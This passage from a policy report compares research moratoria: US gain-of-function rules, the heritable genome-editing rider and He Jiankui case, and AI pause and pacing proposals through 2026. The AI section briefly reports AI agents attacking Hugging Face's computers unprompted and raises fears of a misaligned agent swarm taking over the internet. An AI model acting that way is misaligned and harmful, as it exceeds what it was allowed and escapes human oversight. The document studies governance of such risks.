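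The policy provides for review of projects that only might qualify, but it changed the condition for ending their suspension. The 2025 order had tied the suspension to the completion of a new policy. The new policy extends the suspension until agencies have also issued guidance and set up the independent review body. It allows 90 days to set up the body, until 18 October 2026. For the guidance, it allows 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date. In September 2026, 16 months after the order, all the projects that NIH had flagged were still paused, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

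The new system addresses two weaknesses of the 2017 framework. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work needs no review. It should also normally finish a review within 90 days.

The policy's vague definitions may also lead it to stop too much research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said it could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, said it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function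 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). These fears are plausible because a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years, which is a good reason to avoid borderline experiments even when they are allowed.

The ban does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report such work every year, but according to the policy, stopping it would require a new law. The funding ban rests on executive action, so a later president could replace it without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with the 2024 policy.

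## Heritable human genome editing since 2015

The US pauses on gain-of-function research left private work legal, but Congress has gone further with heritable human genome editing, which changes genes that a child will inherit and can pass on. Since December 2015, Congress has prevented even privately funded trials through a one-year budget provision that it has renewed every year. Scientists proposed a five-year worldwide moratorium in 2019 and a ten-year one in 2025, but none exists. He Jiankui's 2018 experiment is the only confirmed case of edited embryos becoming children.

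### Editing patients and editing embryos

CRISPR, the most common editing tool, uses a strand of RNA to guide a DNA-cutting enzyme to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. Base editing, a newer method, chemically changes a single letter without cutting through both strands of the DNA.

Doctors already use these tools on somatic cells, which do not pass genes to children. To treat sickle-cell disease, they remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. A mistake harms only that patient. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so every cell of the resulting child may carry the change, and later generations may inherit it. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) uses the word "heritable" only for editing meant to produce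 a child. Most of the restraint since 2015 concerns this kind of editing, and laboratory research on edited embryos has continued.

The guide can lead the enzyme to a similar sequence elsewhere in the DNA, causing an "off-target" change. A cut in the right place can also do unexpected damage. In Columbia University experiments published in 2020, embryo cells often lost much or all of the chromosome that the enzyme had cut.

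Researchers usually edit the fertilised egg while it is a single cell, but the enzyme may keep working after the cell divides. This can produce a mosaic, an embryo in which only some cells carry the change. A mosaic child could still develop the disease the edit was meant to prevent, and testing may miss the problem because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells. If one cell in five has a harmful change, the faulty cells are scattered at random, and the clinic tests five cells, there is about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) that all five will look healthy.

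Few couples need to take these risks. Clinics can create several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, which causes disease only in people with two copies, on average three-quarters of their embryos will not develop the disease. Editing would help most when no embryo would be healthy, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis.

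### The calls for caution in 2015

In March 2015 two groups of scientists, writing in *Nature* and *Science*, urged restraint. The *Science* group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference forty years earlier. In April a team in Guangzhou reported the first edited human embryos. The team used 86 embryos that could not have become babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. It tested 54 of them and found the intended repair in only four. The edited embryos were mosaics, and the editing enzyme had also cut DNA in the wrong places.

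Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held the first international summit in December 2015. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers concluded that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight.

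The statement had no end date but called for regular reviews as knowledge and opinion changed. Experiments could eventually satisfy the safety condition, but judging when a society has reached consensus is much harder.

Expert opinion soon became more permissive. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that a 2017 report by the US academies suggested that countries could one day allow heritable editing for certain serious diseases, and did not call for a moratorium. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council, which described experts as having moved from opposing the practice while its risks were unknown to accepting it if they could determine the risks accurately.

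### The US budget provision

President Barack Obama signed the budget provision into law on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the summit, according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*. The provision is a rider, a policy condition that Congress attaches to a spending bill. It applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must give permission before a company can test a new drug or biological product on people.

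Under US law, a trial may ordinarily begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review applications for embryo editing, trials could have begun by default. The rider's text for fiscal year 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), instead bars the FDA from acknowledging an application for research that creates or modifies an embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". It also treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day period cannot start.

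The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA in the small structures that supply a cell with energy. Britain legalised the technique in 2015 to help women avoid passing on severe diseases. One critic complained that the rider kept the FDA from overseeing trials while desperate families went to countries with weaker rules (WSHU, 2019).

#### Renewal each year

The rider expires with the spending law that contains it, so by default the FDA can legally consider applications again. In practice, legislators usually start from the previous year's text, so the rider carries over unless someone removes it.

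In May 2019, Sanford Bishop, the Democrat in charge of the House appropriations subcommittee, left the rider restricting FDA review of human embryo gene editing out of its spending bill. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, also disliked the rider because Congress had first added it without debate and it ruled out every application regardless of merit, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). But Robert Aderholt, the Republican who had introduced the rider in 2015, proposed restoring it. Bishop and Lowey accepted his amendment, and the committee approved it by voice vote on 4 June, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. The omission lasted about two weeks and never became law.

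Congress has extended the rider for every fiscal year through 2026. The House bill for 2027 includes it again, still as section 734 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Fiscal year 2027 began without a full budget, and a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally keep the conditions attached to the previous year's money, so the rider should remain in force until then.

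#### What a lapse would change

If the rider lapsed, clinics would still need the FDA's permission to offer edited embryos, and the agency would probably refuse it for now on safety grounds. In 2019, supporters of dropping the rider argued that the FDA would review proposals as it does for other new treatments, Scientific American reported.

The main change would be that the FDA decides instead of Congress. Congress can reject heritable editing as immoral, whereas the FDA judges mainly whether a product is safe and effective, so good evidence of safety could then be enough to start a trial. The United States also has fewer other safeguards than it once did. In 2019 NIH abolished the committee that had reviewed gene therapy since the 1980s, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The Center for Genetics and Society opposes heritable modification, but its *What Rider?* fairly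 describes the provision as the closest thing the country has to a policy preventing it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which only the man had HIV and used CRISPR to disable the CCR5 gene in their embryos. Most strains of HIV need the protein made by this gene to enter cells, and people who naturally lack it are highly resistant to the virus. But the embryos had no disease to cure, and clinics could already protect a child from the father's HIV by washing his sperm.

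News broke on 25 November 2018 that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. Three days later, He Jiankui described the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. His data showed that neither twin had the natural mutation he had hoped to imitate. One had new changes in both copies of CCR5, which probably disabled the gene. The other kept a normal copy, so she gained little or no protection against HIV. The team had known this before transferring her embryo. The data also contained signs of mosaicism, and outside scientists could not rule out harmful off-target changes.

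The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and criticised its weak medical justification, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the participants.

*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that at least half a dozen scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy and kept quiet at his request. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the use of genetically modified embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they set no criminal penalty. The restraint therefore depended on scientists obeying the guidelines or reporting colleagues who did not, and in this case they did neither.

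After the work became public, provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo in a person has faced up to seven years in prison.

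In response to a violation, China replaced weak guidelines with a criminal ban that has no end date. The ban did not result from a temporary measure lasting too long.

Other scientists did not take He Jiankui's violation as permission to do the same. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, announced plans to produce more edited babies. Russia's health ministry called the plans premature, and he is not known to have transferred any edited embryos. Unlike the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, He's experiment gave nobody an advantage that rivals had to match, and his disgrace and imprisonment made imitating him less attractive.

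### The five-year proposal of 2019

In March 2019 Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute genetics research centre in Massachusetts, and 17 co-authors called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited eggs, sperm or embryos to create children. They proposed that governments pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, and suggested five years. Laboratory research and the treatment of patients' own cells could continue. Lander told BioCentury that the group thought it would take five years to resolve the safety problems, consider the wider issues and set up a system of governance.

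Lander's group wanted each country to decide for itself after five years whether to allow heritable editing, rather than have the prohibition end automatically or continue everywhere. A country that wanted to allow a particular edit would first give public notice and consult other countries, perhaps for two years. It would also have to assess openly whether the edit was justified and make sure that its people broadly supported it. A country could also keep its prohibition permanently.

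The proposal divided the scientists who had led earlier efforts at restraint. Berg signed it, but Baltimore opposed it, although he agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified. Cohen reports that Baltimore thought the authors were turning the issue into "one of semantics". Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, said they were rehashing an old discussion, according to The Conversation's *CRISPR gene editing*.

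Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, argued that national laws already amounted to a global ban and that a formal moratorium might cost researchers funding. She was largely right about the laws. The Center for Genetics and Society counted more than 40 countries that had banned heritable genome editing. Many of these laws have no end date, although Israel's does.

Lander agreed that something like a moratorium already existed but wanted countries to settle what would come next. He accepted that countries could not be legally punished for breaking a voluntary pledge and said that international disapproval would have to enforce it. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who doubted that such a pledge would have stopped He Jiankui, since he had worked in secret against a clear scientific consensus. They were probably right about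 him, though a public promise by the Chinese government might have led it to pass a criminal law sooner or encouraged the scientists who knew about his work to speak up.

Some supporters of the moratorium wanted a permanent ban. In *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, the Center for Genetics and Society backed the proposal and predicted that careful deliberation would "lead to a permanent ban". Lander's group and the center could both support a five-year moratorium while hoping for different outcomes, but if governments had adopted it, that disagreement would have returned when it expired.

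Governments never adopted the proposed moratorium, but some writers later assumed they had, so a list of moratoria compiled from their accounts would wrongly include it. For example, the 2024 paper *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, which argues for looser limits, describes a five-year international moratorium that followed He Jiankui's experiment and responds to colleagues who thought it was about to expire.

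### The conditions of 2020 and the third summit

The US academies and Britain's Royal Society chose a different approach. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, published in September 2020, a commission they had set up listed the conditions for a first safe use. Nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make the intended change without unwanted ones, and the commission found that they could not yet do so. The first uses should also meet four further tests:

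- The disease is serious and caused by a single gene.
- The edit produces a version of the gene that is already common in the population.
- Clinics do not edit embryos that would have been healthy anyway.
- The parents have little or no chance of a healthy, genetically related child by other means.

The commission also wanted an international panel to judge whether the science was ready, and a way for scientists to report suspicious work. It left each country to decide whether to allow heritable editing at all.

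A list of conditions avoids an arbitrary date. It may allow a first use sooner than a fixed moratorium would if research goes well, but if research goes badly, the restraint may last for decades without anyone having to defend an extension. The commission's scientific conditions are at least precise enough to test, unlike the broad consensus that the first summit demanded.

The three summits show that experts did not move steadily towards approval.

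| Summit | Verdict on clinical use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2015 | Irresponsible until the conditions are met | Safety, effectiveness, broad societal consensus, regulatory oversight |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | Irresponsible at this time, but time to plan a route to trials | Compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, independent oversight, long-term follow-up |
| London, 2023 | Unacceptable at this time | Safety, effectiveness, legal approval, rigorous oversight |

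In 2018 the organisers condemned He Jiankui's experiment and, in the same statement, called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They also dropped the demand for societal consensus. In 2023 the organisers did not repeat the call for a pathway, and the Royal Society, in its statement, again asked whether anyone should use the technology at all.

### The ten-year proposal and new companies

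In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include biotechnology companies, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025) cited too little evidence of safety, few uses for the technique while other therapies were improving, and no global ethical consensus. Bruce Levine, a former ISCT president, said that scientists lacked the tools to make the technique safe "for at least the next 10 years" (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

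The organisations paid more attention to enforcement than Lander's group had. They wanted stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorised work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. These measures partly answer Kaan and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law was likely to work and recommended indirect pressure together with consensus among people in the field. But the statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out.

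The organisations also have an interest in the outcome. Many of their members develop treatments for patients' own cells, and the organisations warned in their statement that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of all genetic medicine. Their safety argument may still be correct. However, most of their members, unlike the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974, would lose little if a moratorium on embryo editing continued after ten years, so they would have less reason to press for its end.

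In 2025 at least three American start-ups were pursuing heritable editing: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, and said it would first study whether the technique could be safe. That November, ISCT and its partners repeated their call, citing reports of "commercial efforts to normalize" heritable editing (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Human reproductive cloning never attracted comparable investors, so legislators may find restraint harder to maintain for heritable editing.

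### Developments in 2026

In June 2026 researchers reported using base editing on human embryos at the single-cell stage. Some scientists feared that the work could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that the method might make it possible to engineer embryos but was not yet safe enough. According to a Chemical & Engineering News headline about the result, reproduced by ISCT, base editing "fixes some mutations and creates others".

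Better methods may weaken some older objections. The first summit warned that a genetic change would be hard to remove once it entered the population. In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing edits undermine the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversal might protect later generations, but it would not help the first edited child if an off-target change had already harmed them.

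Other ethicists want binding rules before the technique is ready. In the medical journal *JAMA* in October, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)).

South Africa is reconsidering its position. Its health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. A national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow the practice and for what purposes (Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). A decision to allow it could affect the American rider. Peter Marks, then the FDA official responsible for gene therapies,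 said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries permitted heritable editing (Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*).

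## AI pauses proposed and tried from 2023 to December 2026

As with heritable genome editing, people have proposed much longer pauses in AI than anyone has carried out. The proposed pauses range from six months to however long it takes to make a new kind of AI safe. The halts and delays that had taken effect by December 2026 were far smaller, and most were imposed by one company, Anthropic, on its own Claude models.

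### The six-month letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had come out eight days earlier. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

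The signatories left it unclear when the six-month pause should end. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, but the signatories did not explain what should happen if the rules were late. They also wrote that companies should develop powerful AI only when "confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. A government could have continued the pause for years if it treated this as the exit condition, or let training resume in September 2023 if it went by the date.

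No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept developing GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, but that was because OpenAI's rivals were still catching up, not because companies had complied.

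Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that 2023 was too early for a pause. He asked what researchers would have done with the extra time, since that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He said that studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for technical safety research, but a weaker one to the letter's other aims, which included new regulators and a system of audits, because governments could have started on those without better models to study.

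### Two proposals of 2025 to stop superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This was a proposal for a moratorium, since the prohibition would end once those conditions were met.

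Surveys could measure both expert opinion and public support, but the signatories set no threshold for either and named nobody to judge whether it had been met. The organisers of the first summit on genome editing asked for "broad societal consensus" in 2015, and the organisers of the next one dropped the demand in 2018.

The following month, a group of AI governance researchers published the full text of a draft international agreement to hold back superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely". Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, forbid dangerous research and track AI chips to check that members complied. The researchers accepted that this would be costly for industry and financial markets but thought that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

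The draft AI agreement addresses cheating better than the statement does. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, but a few researchers can improve an algorithm on ordinary computers. Negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned the nuclear tests that their instruments could detect and left underground tests legal. The draft is meant to stop both large training runs and the research that is harder to detect, so it needs more intrusive checks than the test ban did.

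### From pausing to pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign for people whose employers were competing with one another.

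Lifland and his co-authors work for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A week after the letter they suggested four ways for the US government to pace its own companies:

- Temporary pause: companies stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to run finished models for customers. This would last only until rules that let training resume were ready.
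- Fixed shares of computing power: companies spend at least 70 per cent on serving outside users and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else.
- Older models for research: companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Risk limit: independent assessors estimate the danger from each company and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

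The group considered the risk limit ideal in principle but the hardest option to run. The example figure is also very loose, since a company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12).

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

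He wanted slower progress but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. The second step needed government support, partly because some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult.

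Rival companies accepted outside checks more readily than limits on speed. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). None of the accord's measures requires a company to stop or slow down.

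OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later went further by proposing common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would promise not to cross the limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

Pachocki himself listed several problems, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that companies could game the measure. For example, they could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text. The three still thought such a limit would be better than nothing.

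On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. The main proposals differ most in their conditions for ending a pause.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Stated term | Exit condition | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A stop to training systems beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared safety rules | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Unclear |
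| Statement, October 2025 | A stop to developing superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | The stop continues |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | A stop to developing superintelligence | None | Safe development becomes possible | Member states | The stop continues |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | The means to slow down | None | None | Governments | Development continues |
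| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Slower progress | 60–90 days for each model | The date | A government agency, which may lengthen it | The company may use the model |
| Pachocki's limits, 2026 | A stop at an agreed level | None | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers | The limit stays |

### Halts and delays that took effect

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal supports the AI Futures Project's view that the government could restrain AI companies with little preparation. But the order covered finished models from one company, and officials can more easily check whether a product is on sale than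 whether researchers are improving its successor.

Anthropic's own restraints apply to development as well as sales. Amodei (2026) described them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards the legislation he wanted.

| Anthropic's measure | What stops | Stated term | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Enough progress on safety and security |
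| Halt to general release | Public launches of new frontier models | None | Better filters against misuse |
| Trial of a waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to build later ones | 14 days for each model | The date |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It would also work on protecting the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release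 of its next AI model* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day, although a newly listed company's share price can move that much for other reasons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which would mean that more progress fits into a six-week delay than it did then.

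The halt to general release is a separate measure, although some news reports treated the two as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but it quotes Amodei describing a release halt that had already begun. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.

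The release halt has no end date, and Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough. That resembles the licensing pauses at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could meet its own conditions for resuming and was under pressure to do so. Anthropic also has an incentive to end the halt, since it cannot sell a model it does not release. By 5 December the pretraining delay had not reached its first deadline, so it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's pauses will end on time.

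### What a waiting period would delay

Companies already use AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Amodei described a more extreme case, "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thought AI might soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

A waiting period is meant to keep development between those extremes. For the first 60 to 90 days after finishing a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, a company would be allowed to test it but not to use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could later make the wait much longer. Training would continue, and so would research with older models.

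An invented example shows how the effect builds up. Suppose each new model takes six units of research. A company's first model can do one unit a month, and each later model works twice as fast as the one before. The company has just finished its second model and wants three more.

| Model to be built | Months without a waiting period | Months with a two-month waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 3 | 4 |
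| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.25 | 8 |

For the first two months of work on the third model, the company uses its first model, which completes two of the six units. The second model then completes the remaining four in another two months, so the waiting period delays the third model by only one month. But the company loses time again on each later model, and the total delay of 2.75 months is longer than a single waiting period.

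The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate these delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported the results for two milestones. One is AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
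|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, then apply the improvements when training starts.

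These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they depend on generous assumptions. For the 60–90 day version, the forecasters assumed the rule would take effect in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the delay by making many small upgrades. The 14-day estimate depends on Anthropic continuing its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress, which the company has not promised to do.

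Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results are similar to Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both used the same underlying model. If that model overstates how much AI speeds up research, for example, both sets of estimates could be too high, since a company would lose less by waiting to use its newest AI.

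That model starts from very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies slowed down substantially. They relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's speed had increased about two times, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Even if the estimates are right, the waiting period falls well short of Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock pointed out that his proposals would not add that much time. An agency could lengthen the wait, but it would need to do so early because each advance speeds up work on the next.

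The AI Futures Project has compared two ways to slow AI research, waiting periods and a cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, published in November, elifland and romeo (2026) judged the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has a larger effect later, as AI does more of the research.

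In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) instead proposed that a company should have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argued that this would help people find and fix alignment problems and stop a company from gaining a research advantage from a model it kept secret. But the proposal conflicts with Anthropic's halt to general release, because a model that is too easy to misuse would have to stay out of AI research until the company could release it safely. This might tempt the company to release the model too soon.

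### Amodei's objection to a full pause and the case for one

In November, Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever concluded that it could not build AI safely.

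Amodei considered legislating either a limit on computing power for AI research or a rule that would block training or deployment if safety had not kept up with capability. He preferred the rule because it would reward companies for making their models safer. It could still lead to a pause for an individual company or model, but he objected to stopping everyone regardless of what their safety work had achieved.

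The AI Futures Project wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The US government would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and would point to the pause as evidence that it was serious. The draft agreement of November 2025 is one model for such a deal. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

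The two sides disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and said an extra year or two would be enough to make a great difference. Lifland thinks reaching a very small risk would take a slowdown of many years, even with AI helping with the safety research. Amodei puts the usual US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, so if he is right, the United States can cover much of the delay by itself without falling behind. The slowdown of many years that Lifland describes is possible only with China's agreement.

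Nobody has a tested method for making superintelligence safe, so neither estimate is based on one. That uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a longer pause than Amodei wants, but it does not prove that a pause would produce one.

Lifland and colleagues argued in August that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This answers Amodei's objection about competition with China well for companies that follow the leader, but less well for China's own discoveries, which an American pause would not prevent.

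Amodei also has to explain why Anthropic should stay at the front if speed is dangerous. He argues that a leading company can persuade others to adopt safer practices, partly because people choose employers with a good record. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a race to improve safety is not worthwhile if even the best company's standards are far too low.

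The AI Futures Project's plan covers what the United States should do if negotiations succeed or fail, but it sets no deadline for deciding that they have failed. Opponents of a pause fear that it could become indefinite if its end is this uncertain.

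## The argument that an AI pause would become permanent, and the replies

Matthew Barnett warned of an endless AI pause in the 2023 essay where he divided earlier moratoria into two classes. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm. He thought an indefinite pause would probably do harm, and that campaigning for a pause in general made an indefinite one more likely.

### Barnett's three routes

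Barnett saw three ways an indefinite pause could come about. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, out of the kind of fear people have of human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and keep extending it, as he thought Germany had done with nuclear power in 2011. Or they could write rules so strict that they worked like a ban, as he believed the US had done with nuclear power.

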